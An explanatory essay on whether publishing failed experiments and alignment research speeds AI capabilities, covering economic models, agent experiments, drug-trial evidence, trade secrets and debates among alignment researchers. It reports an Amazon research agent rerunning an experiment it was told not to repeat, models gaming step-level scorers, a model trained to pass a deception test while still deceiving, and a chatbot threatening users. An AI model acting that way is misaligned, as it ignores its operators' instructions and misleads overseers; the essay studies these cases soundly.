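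Their model has two firms and two lines of research. The risky line either earns a large prize or turns out to be a dead end. In AI, it could be a new training method meant to stop a system from making up answers altogether. The safe line is sure to work eventually but earns much less. It could be a modest fix, such as having the system look up its answers. On each line, the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. Both firms start on the risky line, and neither can return to a line it has left. Successes are public, but neither firm can see which line the other is working on or whether the other has hit a dead end.

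Suppose firm A discovers that the risky line of research is a dead end and moves to the safe one. If A announces the discovery, firm B will move too, and A will have to race for the smaller prize. If A says nothing, B will carry on with the hopeless method, and A will have the safe line to itself for a while. Silence has no downside for A, so A will stay silent unless the safe line is worthless.

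Society loses in two ways, which Akcigit and Liu call the dead-end inefficiency and the early-switching inefficiency. The first is the work B does on a line of research that A already knows to be dead. The second arises because B hears nothing from A and begins to doubt the risky line. If the line were good, A might have announced a success by now, so A could have found a dead end and quietly moved on. B may eventually give up on a line that is good.

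If μ is the chance that B originally gave the risky line, and λ is A's monthly rate of reaching an answer, then B's estimate after *t* months of silence is:

**μ / (1 + (1 − μ) × λ × t)**

The 2013 working-paper version has a numerical example based on figures from the American drug industry. The risky line starts with a 17% chance of being good, and the faster firm reaches an answer at a rate of 6.5% a month. After 36 months with no news, the slower firm puts the chance at about 6% and switches. The faster firm stays until somebody finds an answer, because hearing nothing from a slow rival is weaker evidence that the line is bad.

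In this example, the two firms together spend 14.9 years of work on risky research for each successful drug. Sharing what they knew would cut that to 11 years and lower the cost per drug from $499 million to $382 million. Even an expected profit of only $1 from the safe line, after research costs, is enough motive to hide dead ends, and the resulting duplicated work destroys $19.3 million, or 12% of the value that cooperating firms would create.

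The $1 result shouldn't be taken too literally. It assumes that silence has no downside and disclosure brings no benefit, but AI researchers gain reputation and job offers from publishing. In AI, the runner-up can do very well, as DeepSeek did with R1. A firm that gains something from openness might accept a little more competition on the safe line.

Akcigit and Liu's model suggests that competing developers already withhold their failures, which is part of what Leake asks for. Reports of failures from people who aren't competing, such as academics and small safety teams, could then be unusually valuable to a developer because it gets so few from its competitors. But a large developer also has unpublished failures of its own, which may already include the honesty team's method.

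### Would disclosure always speed things up?

Other economic models give a less clear answer. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2022), in *Negative results in science*, consider two players who each receive private evidence about a risky project and compete to invest first. A player about to invest doesn't know whether the rival has already seen bad news and dropped out. Both therefore wait for more evidence, and investment comes later than it would if the evidence were public. This fits the idea that publishing failures speeds up others. But a later version, *Information disclosure in preemption races*, finds that rules requiring more disclosure from everyone may backfire, especially when competition is severe.

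*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) suggests instead that sharing results can slow experimentation. In its model, two players take turns choosing between a familiar option and a risky one, and each can see what the other chooses. They always experiment more when the outcomes are private than when they are public, and sometimes they experiment too much. A player who can see the other's results has a reason to wait and let the other run the test. So publishing failures could make each experiment more useful to the field but lead laboratories to run fewer of them. The model leaves out the race for a single prize that drives Akcigit and Liu's result, and AI development has elements of both models.

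Some duplication may also be worth having. Chatterjee and Evans (2004), in *Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure*, model two firms that choose between two projects while watching each other's choices. If the projects differ only in how likely they are to be the right one, the firms divide their effort efficiently. If the projects also differ in cost, the firms may duplicate too much or too little.

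### Paying firms to report failures

Akcigit and Liu also work out how to get firms to disclose their dead ends. A firm can't easily sell the information directly, because a buyer won't pay before knowing what it is and doesn't need to pay afterwards. Instead, the firms would deposit money with a neutral mediator. When one firm reports and proves a dead end, the mediator publishes the finding and pays that firm from its rival's deposit. Both firms then move to the safe line.

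The payment must be large enough that a firm would rather report a dead end at once than delay, or walk away and keep the safe line to itself. Both firms must also expect to do at least as well as without the scheme. In the drug example, with a safe line worth $10 million after costs, the slower firm would receive $4.7 million for reporting a dead end and the faster one $1.8 million. The slower firm gets more because disclosure forces it to race a stronger competitor. The scheme would recover about $22 million in lost value. Matros, Ponomareva and colleagues find in *Search without looking* that a third party could also reduce duplication by giving each searcher its own zone.

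Akcigit and Liu don't claim that their scheme is practical. The right payments depend on details of the model, and a mediator must be able to verify that a dead end is real. In mathematics, a proof of impossibility would be enough. For the honesty team, the mediator would have to decide whether the method could never work or whether the team had set its penalty ten times too high.

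## Evidence on what happens when failures are shared

The calculations about laboratories working through a list of ideas assume that people read failure reports and act on them. This is hard to observe, because an experiment that somebody decided not to run leaves no record. AI agents are easier to study because researchers can show one agent a record of earlier failures, hide it from another, and compare the results.

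### Agents that read about earlier failures

*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* tests the effect of sharing failures between agents on scientific programming tasks. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried each task without help and passed 31.6% of them. A fresh agent with no knowledge of the first attempt did no better. A separate agent then turned the failed attempt into a short record of what the first agent had tried, how it failed, how widely the failure probably applied, and what to try instead. A fresh agent that read this record passed 36.8%.

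There were only 38 tasks, so those percentages correspond to 12 and 14 passes, a gain of two tasks. If the records made no difference and luck alone changed the outcome on two tasks, both changes would favour the records one time in four.

The test also compared two ways of learning from failed attempts. An agent that saw the raw code and error messages from its earlier attempts passed 17 tasks (44.7%) within three attempts. An agent that read a single record distilled from three failed attempts passed 18 (47.4%), but it had a fourth attempt, which the other agent didn't get.

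The distilled record was shorter than the raw output, at 795 tokens (small chunks of text) compared with 1,109, but writing it also used tokens. Counting the failed attempts, the writing and the final attempt, the distilled version used about 101,000 tokens on a typical task, while raw feedback used 56,000. Like the honesty team's three weeks of writing, the extra work makes more sense if several readers will use the result.

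These records can contain solutions as well as reports of failure. In one task, an agent had to predict one person's brain signals from another's. It tried three times to train a neural network and ran out of time on every attempt. The record included a diagnosis, that slow training was the common problem, and advice to use a simple linear regression instead. The next agent followed the advice and passed.

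The same problem affects the paper's most striking result. Agents first simulated several kinds of wave and recorded 43 failures and 15 successes. Other agents then worked on three new problems. They solved none without records, one with only the success records, and all three with only the failure records. But some "failure" records also named settings that worked, so the result doesn't clearly show that failures are more useful than successes. When the agent with the unstable simulation changed one component, it used a damping level that a record had already listed as working for the same starting conditions. The paper acknowledges that without this number, the agent would have known what to avoid but not what to use.

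Records from one problem can also mislead agents on another. On a different set of wave equations, agents solved none of four problems without records, two with the old records, and three with records made for the new equations. On one problem, the old records led the agent to a family of methods that suited the earlier equations but not the new ones. Agents with both sets also solved three, but they missed a problem that agents with only the old records had solved.

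### What happens when agents can't see each other's results

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a larger system in which nine agents propose experiments, criticise each other's proposals, and keep shared lists of successes and dead ends. In one test, the agents tried to improve the training of a small language model, with five minutes for each run. The score, which started at 0.998, measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better.

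Gao and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what mattered:

| Version | Agents see others' failures | Agents see others' successes | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | 0.9777 |
| No comments between agents | Yes | Yes | 0.9814 |
| No analysts | Yes | Yes | 0.9817 |
| Fixed teams | Yes | Yes | 0.9833 |
| Isolated agents | No | No | 0.9833 |

The isolated agents did worse than the full system, partly because they duplicated work. Five of the six found the same first improvement, a smaller batch of training data per step, within their first two experiments. Gao and colleagues estimate that such duplicates used up about a third of the budget, and suggest that a shared list of dead ends would have prevented them. But this improvement worked, so a list of failures alone would not have included it.

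No version of the system hid only failures, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of sharing them. The isolated group also had fewer agents and lacked the analysts, who proposed experiments and tracked what the others had learned in the full system. Removing only the analysts raised the score to 0.9817. The full system ran 71 experiments and the isolated agents ran 50, but this probably made little difference because the full system had reached its best score by about the 45th. Agents in fixed teams could see every recorded failure and still did as badly as the isolated agents.

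The results also varied between tasks. Isolation cut the score on a cell-communication task by more than half, from 0.924 to 0.435. On a task about predicting a drug side effect, it lowered the score only from 0.867 to 0.853, which is within the range of the full system's repeated runs.

Another test gave a single agent the same list of dead ends and the same improved language model that the team started with. The team found seven improvements in 93 experiments, although one was only a new measurement of the starting model. The single agent found none in 100. It kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values and never tried the change that gave the team its first improvement. The list may have spared it some useless experiments, but it needed better ideas about what to try.

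### Agents that repeat recorded failures

An agent can also have the right information and ignore it. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon spent twelve weeks using agents to improve the company's book recommendations, with more than 220 experiments on two systems.

In one system, training for 100 passes through the data made the model fit its training examples too closely and do worse on new ones. The researchers noted this in the agent's instructions and told it not to repeat the test, but it did so at least six times, often arguing that circumstances had changed. In the other system, agents lost about five of some 60 rounds of experiments to failures already on record, and each round usually took 9 to 19 hours.

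Chandran and colleagues think the written record reduced such repeats without eliminating them. They did not run the same campaign without a record, so the size of the reduction is unknown. If they noticed most of the repeats, then repeats made up a small share of all experiments, perhaps 4% in one system and 8% in the other.

Some ideas recorded as failures can still work, so it can be reasonable to argue that circumstances have changed. AutoScientists sensibly lets an agent propose something in a range that has already failed, but only if the agent explains what is different this time.

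The Amazon project also shows that a large collection of failures can be more useful than any one of them. The team wanted its system to meet three criteria at once when it sorted books into groups. After more than 150 experiments in which no configuration met all three, the researchers concluded that the criteria conflicted. They stopped looking for a better configuration and designed a separate step to fix the groups afterwards. A rival who read that conclusion might save months, rather than the one experiment saved by reading only about the 100-pass failure.

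### Have language models made failures more useful?

In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) argues that scientists used to have a good reason to leave failures unpublished, because finding a relevant one in a huge literature could take longer than repeating the experiment. A language model can search thousands of reports in minutes, so reports that nobody had time to read could become useful.

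If that is right, publishing failures will speed up other developers more in future than it did in the past. Old reports could also become useful. If the honesty team posted its results today, they might attract no human readers and still help an agent that comes across the same idea in three years.

There could be a lot of unpublished material to add. Lee cites a comparison of psychology papers in which 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, versus 44% of papers that journals had agreed to publish before anyone knew the outcome. In machine learning, a review of 82 papers on simulating fluids found that 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and that 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons.

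Lee also suggests that published failures could improve training data. A model trained mostly on reports of successful experiments might overestimate how likely new ones are to succeed. Published failures could correct this, and future models would learn from them even if nobody looked them up. In one study Lee cites, adding failed chemical reactions to a language model's training data improved its predictions of how other reactions would turn out. This is a capabilities gain from failure data, but in a narrow area where it is fairly clear what counts as failure.

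Lee did not test the general argument, and acknowledges that it rests partly on an analogy with human scientists, who get better by remembering what went wrong. Lee proposes an experiment in which models would predict the results of 200 to 500 clinical trials after reading about related successes, failures, both, or neither, and expects that reading only about successes would make the predictions worse. In the wave experiments, agents that read only about successes did slightly better than agents that read nothing, but this is weak evidence because the experiments covered only three problems.

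Easy searching also doesn't help much if nobody can interpret the reports. Lee wants reports to say whether an experiment failed because of poor methods, because the idea was wrong, or for reasons that remain unclear, and warns that many careless reports might be worse than none. The Amazon agents had a more basic problem than search, since the warning about 100 passes was already in their instructions.

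### When AI companies describe their failures

Large AI developers sometimes publish failures. In 2025, Google DeepMind published disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding concepts inside a model. DeepSeek's R1 paper, a better-known case from capabilities research, describes two unsuccessful attempts at training a model to reason.

In one attempt, DeepSeek used a second model to score each step of the reasoning, instead of only checking the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to judge whether it was correct. The model in training could also learn to get high scores without reasoning better. The other attempt used Monte Carlo tree search, which systems such as AlphaGo use to explore possible moves in a game. Text can continue in far more ways than a board game can, and DeepSeek couldn't train a good enough model to guide the search.

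Both methods were popular guesses about how OpenAI had built o1, so other groups were likely to try them. After R1 appeared, many groups instead trained models with simple rewards for correct final answers. But the same paper showed that this simpler method worked, so outsiders can't tell how many groups gave up on tree search because DeepSeek had failed with it and how many because DeepSeek had given them something easier to copy.

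DeepSeek also warned that its failures did not prove the methods could never work. Two weeks earlier, Microsoft researchers had reported that small models combining tree search with step-by-step scoring did well on mathematics problems. A reader who concluded from DeepSeek's report that the methods could not work would have been wrong, at least for small models doing mathematics.

The Chinese company MiniMax provides a clearer example of rivals taking note of a failure. Standard transformers use full attention, which compares each token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for this step. Efficient attention saves computing power by skipping or compressing some of these comparisons. MiniMax used mostly efficient attention in its M1 model but went back to full attention for M2 in October 2025.

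MiniMax (2025) explained that efficient attention could not yet reliably beat full attention in a working product. Its earlier hybrid design had looked as good as full attention on the usual tests, but larger models using the design turned out to be worse at complex reasoning, a weakness that a small experiment would have missed. According to VentureBeat, the models had trouble connecting clues scattered across a long document.

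*Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025) is a blog post by a researcher on a competing team that was building hybrid models. When the news came out, the researcher first worried that the team was about to waste a lot of computing power on a dead end. Within four days, people online were declaring efficient attention dead. After a closer reading, the researcher decided that MiniMax's claim was much narrower than that.

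The post shows that a failure report can make a competitor reconsider an expensive plan, but it doesn't establish that the team changed course. Other developers carried on. Moonshot AI published a new hybrid design the same week and claimed that it beat full attention, although it must have done most of the work before MiniMax's explanation appeared. MiniMax had also said that it was still working on efficient attention, so anyone who abandoned the approach because of M2 would have given up on something MiniMax was still pursuing. VentureBeat later reported that the company's M3 series would use a new form of efficient attention, with a claimed 15.6-fold increase in response speed.

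### How drug companies react to rivals' failures

The best measurements of how competitors respond to failures come from the drug industry. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied drug projects between 1997 and 2014, focusing on phase II trials, which are usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. About a third of the projects that start phase II go on to phase III.

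Krieger measured how often companies ended their own drug projects after a competitor abandoned a drug in phase II or III. He compared this with how often companies ended similar projects without such news, allowing for projects being more likely to end at some stages than at others. He also separated competitors by whether their drugs targeted the same disease and whether their drugs acted on the body in the same way.

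| Competitor's failed drug | Change in the rate at which companies ended their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same mechanism | More than doubled |
| Different disease, same mechanism | Rose by 18% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No change on average |

These are relative changes, so if companies normally ended 3% of such projects each quarter, an 18% rise would raise that to about 3.5% and a doubling would raise it to 6%.

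A competitor's failure improves a company's sales prospects but also suggests that the underlying science may not work. Companies reacted mostly to the scientific evidence. When the failed drug had only the disease in common with their own, they became more likely to continue their project, but only in markets with few other competitors. They reacted less to any kind of news when their own drug had reached the final stage of trials, presumably because they could then rely on their own data.

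Krieger gives a more recent example from 2018, when the company Incyte announced that a cancer drug had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same mechanism, citing Incyte's failure. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of its own version, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

By Krieger's rough estimate, companies would have spent about 420 more project-years (1,683 project-quarters) on phase II trials if they had not learned from each other's failures, an increase of 3.7%. He estimates that this learning shifted more than $2 billion to other uses.

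Two drugs with the same mechanism may fail independently for the same reason, which can make it look as if one company copied the other's decision. Krieger repeated the analysis on projects that were less likely to have failed on their own, and concluded that independent failures did not explain the results. The study doesn't show that the companies were right to stop, since some may have abandoned drugs that would have worked. It also doesn't show that successful drugs reached patients sooner.

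These companies often reacted without knowing much about why the competitor had failed. News of a failure is useful in this industry even without an explanation, because drug companies disclose the drug, its mechanism (if they know it) and the disease in patents and public trial registers before the result comes in. Competitors therefore know which approach to reconsider.

Krieger also found signs that companies were more willing to start risky projects when more competitors were testing the same mechanism. He argues that they expected to hear about competitors' results and could then stop early, which made starting less of a commitment. This differs from the economic model in which players who can see each other's results experiment less. Drug companies have little reason to wait for others' results, because patents and long trials reward those who start early.

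*The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development*, a study of biotechnology companies, suggests that firms give too little attention to failures that are less noticeable and cost less. A write-up of a failed three-month project with one small model would probably describe a failure of this kind.

Scientists outside the drug industry also say they use other people's failures. Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers for *The benefits of sharing null results*, and 27% of them had at some point changed a planned study to avoid repeating one that found nothing, while 13% had cancelled a study for that reason. People who care about null results were probably more likely to answer, so the true shares may be lower. The question also covered whole careers, so a researcher who cancelled one study in twenty years would count towards the 13%.

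More respondents said null results had helped them do something new, whether developing a hypothesis (39%), adapting a method (34%) or finding inspiration for a later study (33%). This suggests the explanations and methods in a failure report may matter more to readers than the warning.

One materials scientist in the survey described publishing evidence that an area of research on removing sulphur from coal rested on false positive results. Work in the area more or less stopped. The paper had many readers but few citations, because nobody was writing papers that would have cited it. Citation counts would therefore understate the influence of a failure report like this one.

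### Why the law protects knowledge of what doesn't work

Drug companies have to disclose a good deal about their trials, but most AI companies can keep failed experiments secret. Trade-secret law can help them do so.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. This can include *negative know-how*, or knowledge of what doesn't work. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which most American states have adopted in some form, gives the example of a finding, after long and expensive research, that a process will not work. The law treats this finding as valuable because a competitor who had it could skip the research.

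In 1986 a federal appeals court hearing a dispute over furnaces for recovering metal from scrap was not convinced that knowing what to avoid was fundamentally different from knowing what to do, because the first often leads to the second. The records in the wave experiments likewise ruled out one setting for the agents and pointed them to another.

A researcher who moves from one AI company to another may remember that a certain training method failed at full scale. If the old company kept the failure secret, using that knowledge in the new job could be unlawful. The rule would be hard to enforce, though. The old company would have to show that its competitor avoided an experiment because of the secret, possibly without a copied file as evidence. Researchers also can't easily ignore what they know when they choose what to work on next.

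Trade-secret law does not stop others from discovering a secret independently. It also does not protect information that the owner has published, so a company that writes up a failure gives up a legal advantage as well as a practical one. Failures are also easier to hide than successes, because a finished product may reveal something about the method that worked but rarely shows what its makers abandoned.

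*Rewarding Failure* (Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki, 2024) argues that the law gives inventors ways to profit from success but no easy way to profit from what they learn by failing. In its account, inventors therefore disclose too little, and others repeat work that leads nowhere. The paper models research as a series of stages and considers remedies including trade secrets, research subsidies and a property right in failed results that would work somewhat like a patent. It also looks at private arrangements, such as joint ventures and agreements to exchange trade secrets.

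A patent-like right might let the honesty team publish its failure and charge companies that benefit from it. But a company benefits by not running an experiment, so the team would have trouble proving that anyone owed it money. A subsidy avoids this problem by paying the team directly, though the funder must judge which failures deserve the money. Two large developers with many failures each could exchange them privately without putting a price on any single one, but this would exclude everybody else, including independent safety researchers.

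### The graphite mistake

The best-known case of a false dead end comes from the race to build a nuclear reactor. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water. Graphite was cheap and plentiful, but the Germans depended on a single plant in Norway for most of their heavy water.

In 1940 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. They reported in January 1941 that even very pure graphite absorbed too many to be useful. The usual explanation for the mistake is that their graphite contained traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can spoil the material. Some accounts instead blame air trapped between the blocks.

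Physicists at Columbia University had already obtained a much more encouraging result in the spring of 1940. Leo Szilard wanted to keep it secret. Enrico Fermi thought this was absurd, but their colleague George Pegram sided with Szilard, and the group did not publish the measurement. Szilard also suspected impurities were a problem and pressed manufacturers for purer graphite. In December 1942 Fermi's team used graphite to build the first working reactor. The Germans concentrated on heavy water and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

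People often use this story to argue for secrecy in dangerous research. If Columbia had published, German physicists would have had a good reason to doubt Bothe's figure. But Columbia withheld a positive result about graphite, so the case supports withholding successes more directly than withholding failures. Bothe's report was also secret. It misled the few people who could read it, and nobody outside Germany had the chance to correct it.

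Historians disagree about how much the mistake mattered. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the American bomb, argued in 2000 that it deprived the Germans of their best route to a reactor. The historian Mark Walker gives more weight to money and materials. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle pointed out in 1941 that impurities could explain Bothe's result. German army officials considered making purer graphite but thought it would cost too much, and they expected to get enough heavy water from Norway.

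Bothe's mistake may have delayed a German reactor, but it probably didn't decide who built the bomb first. According to Walker, at least some of the people in charge knew that graphite might work after all and chose heavy water anyway. Germany would also have been a long way from a bomb even with a working reactor. The American project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, while the German army decided in early 1942 not to attempt anything on an industrial scale.

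### From drug trials to frontier AI

Krieger's study would be hard to repeat for the largest AI developers. It relied on public records of when each project started, what it tested and when it stopped, and AI developers don't publish such records. If one of them quietly ended a project after reading about MiniMax's attention tests, outsiders wouldn't know about the project or the decision to end it.

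Drug trials are also harder to repeat than small AI experiments. A phase II trial can take years and involve several hundred patients, so a company has good reason to take a competitor's failure seriously. A large AI developer could repeat the honesty team's small experiment in days, and would probably trust its own result more. Failures that appear only in very large models are more like failed drug trials, because checking them might require another huge training run. Krieger's results are therefore a better guide to what happens when a large developer reports an expensive failure than when a small safety team reports a failed experiment.

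The agent experiments are closer to AI research, but they used small models and short tasks. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. The failure records also came from the same research project and followed a format designed for agents, so a public paper would usually be less relevant and less convenient.

These studies measured passed tasks, model scores and cancelled projects. None measured whether publishing a failure made a more capable AI system arrive sooner. A developer that cancels a hopeless project can move its staff and chips to something better, which would normally speed up its progress. The size of that gain depends on what the developer does next, and there is no public data on that.

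Researchers could get better evidence by running experiments with agents, without waiting for companies to open their records. They could give some agents a plain list of failed methods, others the same list with explanations and working alternatives, and others nothing. With several hundred tasks instead of 38, the comparison would show how much of the benefit comes from knowing what failed and how much from the added advice.

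## Whether publishing safety research advances capabilities

A chatbot company could use the honesty team's results as easily as another safety team could. Leake, a co-founder of the alignment theory group Orthogonal, thinks the same is true of nearly all alignment research, and argued in May 2024 that alignment researchers should stop publishing it. Many of the people who replied were also alignment researchers, and they disagreed about whether, and how much, their field's papers speed up capabilities.

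### Leake's argument for silence

The argument has four premises:

- Many more people are trying to build powerful AI than are trying to align it, and they have much more money.
- Research almost never helps alignment alone. An aligned design is only a few changes away from an unaligned one, and work that makes AI easier to understand or more helpful is useful to anybody.
- Alignment is the harder problem, and more of its work has to happen in sequence, with each step waiting for the last. Extra people can't speed up such work much, so alignment researchers need time more than they need each other's papers.
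- A publication that helps capabilities more than alignment does harm even if the effect is tiny, because the overall risk depends on many small effects.

Leake also suspects that alignment researchers reason more carefully than most, and so need other people's insights less than capabilities researchers do. On this view, even drawing attention to something already public can do harm, since most people haven't noticed most of what is public.

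### How critics answer the premises

The critics mostly accept that capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers, but Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, draws the opposite conclusion from this. He argues that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so the side effects of their work should account for little of the field's progress. Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, similarly replied to Leake that capabilities work would grow by less than a tenth even if every safety researcher switched to it.

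The head count also doesn't show which side gains more from a particular paper. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 forum post, pointed out that when a problem is easy because it has many solutions, one more solution adds little. A developer that knows three ways to make its model more accurate may gain nothing from the honesty team's method, while a safety team that knows no way to stop a model from bluffing could gain a great deal.

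The claim that research rarely helps alignment without also advancing capabilities has more support. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Leake's post appeared, defends a version of it. He distinguishes a system that helps its users today from one that would stay safe if it became much more powerful. He argues that research on the first kind makes money, which attracts investment from people who don't bear the risk. Leake makes an exception for some theoretical work, such as research on what an AI should aim at, but warns that an irresponsible company might use that too.

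Leake's premise about sequential work can also support publishing. Suppose the safety work consists of ten steps that each take a year, and not publishing adds a month to each step because researchers must rediscover what their colleagues already know. The work then takes ten months longer, so silence helps only if it delays dangerous systems by more than ten months. Christiano also expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. If he is right, extra time now is worth less than extra time later.

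Some commenters objected that a limit of zero harm would forbid almost everything, but a paper passes Leake's test if it helps alignment more than capabilities, even if it helps both. Leake is right that a small net harm is still a harm. But the smaller the two effects are, the harder it is to tell which is larger, and the premise doesn't help someone who can't tell. Leake later explained that the post was meant to make people weigh the question, because many publish without thinking about it.

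### Chan's challenge to name an example

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, agreed with Leake that some work labelled "alignment" is really capabilities work, but he thought very few capabilities insights, if any, had come from alignment research. He would expect this even without looking at the record, because researchers usually make more progress on their goal than on a related one.

Chan also thought Leake's argument left out experiments. He said that testing ideas is most of the work in capabilities research, and both he and Leo Gao argued that capabilities researchers ignore untested insights. This makes alignment researchers less likely to advance capabilities by accident. An alignment researcher with an idea for faster training would have to train models to find out whether it works, and would probably notice that this was no longer alignment research.

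He also disagreed that alignment researchers need less from each other. A capabilities researcher can change a model and see whether its score improves. Someone with a theory about how a model might deceive its developers often has no score to check and depends more on colleagues to spot mistakes.

Chan asked for examples of alignment papers that had helped capabilities. One commenter who sided with Leake objected that naming the harmful papers would direct more people to them. Chan thought a few clear examples would still do more good than harm, because they would persuade enough researchers to hold back. Failing that, someone could show the list to a trusted third party, who could confirm that it existed without revealing what was on it. Without some check like this, outsiders can't tell whether the list contains any papers.

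A short list wouldn't prove that the danger is small either. If one alignment paper in 500 led to a large capabilities gain, the field could publish 200 papers and still have a 67% chance of seeing no such gain. Chan accepted that insights might be this uneven, but wanted a plausible account of how an alignment paper would produce one of the rare large gains. Most clever ideas in machine learning have turned out not to matter.

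### Did human feedback make chatbots profitable?

People who think safety research has already done harm usually cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF, human raters can't compare every answer a language model gives during training, so a second model learns to predict their preferences and scores the answers.

Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a first step towards solving harder problems, such as supervising a system whose work people can't easily judge. OpenAI later applied the method to its products and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

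Habryka argued in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that this research had advanced capabilities. He thought training on human feedback was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, which had attracted far less attention. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users within two months. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT did as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft.

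Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use, was aimed at the public instead of software developers, and used models that had improved a lot since GPT-3 without most people noticing. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He also thought that training the model to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well as human feedback.

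As evidence, Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, and text-davinci-002, which was not. In comparisons he had seen, the newer model was only modestly better. This evidence is weaker than it looks because OpenAI had trained the older model on answers that human reviewers rated highly, so the comparison shows what reinforcement learning added, not what human judgments added. The two models may also have differed in other ways.

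An average score may be the wrong measure. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about its worst answers, which can end up in the newspapers. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that insulted and threatened some users. Habryka cited an outside guess that Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning from human feedback, and concluded that the method determined whether a company could sell such a product. Another commenter blamed poor training, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that earlier models trained without the method did not. Habryka's argument depends on the guess about Microsoft, but he has a good reason to look beyond average scores.

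The two also disagreed about whether somebody else would soon have done the same work. Christiano thought other developers would have adopted human feedback once it became commercially important. One critic objected that in that case his research had made no difference. Christiano replied that most research only makes things happen sooner, and that this matters. If the method would have arrived within a year anyway, his work brought at most a year of extra safety research and a year of extra commercial pressure, so his argument limits the harm as well as the benefit. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT as a whole brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen.

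The timing matters more than either guess for judging the effect of publishing. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published their first results with the method in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared five years later. According to Habryka, almost no other capabilities-focused developer had set up its own version by then. Anthropic had, but former OpenAI employees founded it. DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained this way, two months before ChatGPT appeared. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on human feedback for language models, was at DeepMind by then.

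The method seems to have spread largely through people who already knew how to use it, and other developers rushed to adopt it only after ChatGPT succeeded. The papers must have made that easier, because developers that wanted to copy ChatGPT could look up how the training worked. But most of the harm that Habryka describes came from OpenAI using its own research, which it could have done without publishing anything.

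### When interpretability becomes useful

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and those in the mechanistic branch try to work out the individual steps of its computation. Nate Soares, whose institute adopted nondisclosure by default in 2018, thinks interpretability research should grow, but in 2023 he argued that researchers shouldn't keep publishing all of it indefinitely.

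Soares's position is narrower than Leake's. He guessed that interpretability was not yet close to producing large capability gains, and that secrecy would slow the field's growth. But he expected that if researchers ever understood models well enough to make a real difference to safety, they would come across serious capability improvements first. They would therefore have to start keeping results private before they reached that point. He also thought it much more important to stop people publishing direct capabilities research.

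It is hard to know when to stop publishing safety research. One researcher quoted in Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, thinks alignment probably requires understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand that performs about as well as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Anyone who could do that could probably also design a much better one. He added in the comments that researchers would often learn only years later whether an insight had helped safety or capabilities more.

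Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways that interpretability could advance capabilities. Researchers might discover something that directly improves a model, a finding might give someone else the idea for an improvement, or interpretability tools might let developers see sooner whether a change to a model has worked. They knew of no direct improvements, but they did know of two papers motivated by an interpretability finding.

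They warn against taking much comfort from this, because interpretability had not done much for safety either. Both uses depend on understanding models well, so tools good enough to detect deception may also be good enough to show developers what to fix. They also mention a harm that doesn't involve capabilities. If safety researchers publish a test for deception, a developer might train a model against it and end up with one that passes the test but deceives people in some other way.

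They advise judging each project separately. A paper that finds one more circuit (a set of connected parts that does a particular job in a network) carries very little risk. A fundamental insight into how networks store information carries more, and researchers might show it to a few trusted people first. Five harmless papers are no evidence that the sixth will be harmless if it is much more important than the others.

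Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in the same post that authors should ask whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher, and stop worrying about less direct effects. He thinks having a large interpretability field is worth some help to capabilities, and that beginners worry far too much, since a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce even a good safety result. This is sensible advice for most people, but it would have been hard to apply to the two papers that Hobbhahn and Chan mention, because the finding that motivated them was about how existing models work and helped capabilities through other people's ideas.

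### From induction heads to new architectures

That finding concerned *induction heads*, parts of a transformer that Anthropic researchers described in 2022. An induction head looks for an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it again. If a story mentions "Captain Okafor" once, an induction head helps the model continue with "Okafor" the next time it reads "Captain". The researchers argued that this mechanism might explain much of a model's ability to learn from text in its prompt.

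Researchers elsewhere were trying to replace full attention, the computation-heavy step in transformers that MiniMax later tried to do without. One alternative, the state-space model, keeps a running summary of the text, which takes much less computation on long documents. But these models were worse at language than transformers, and it wasn't clear why.

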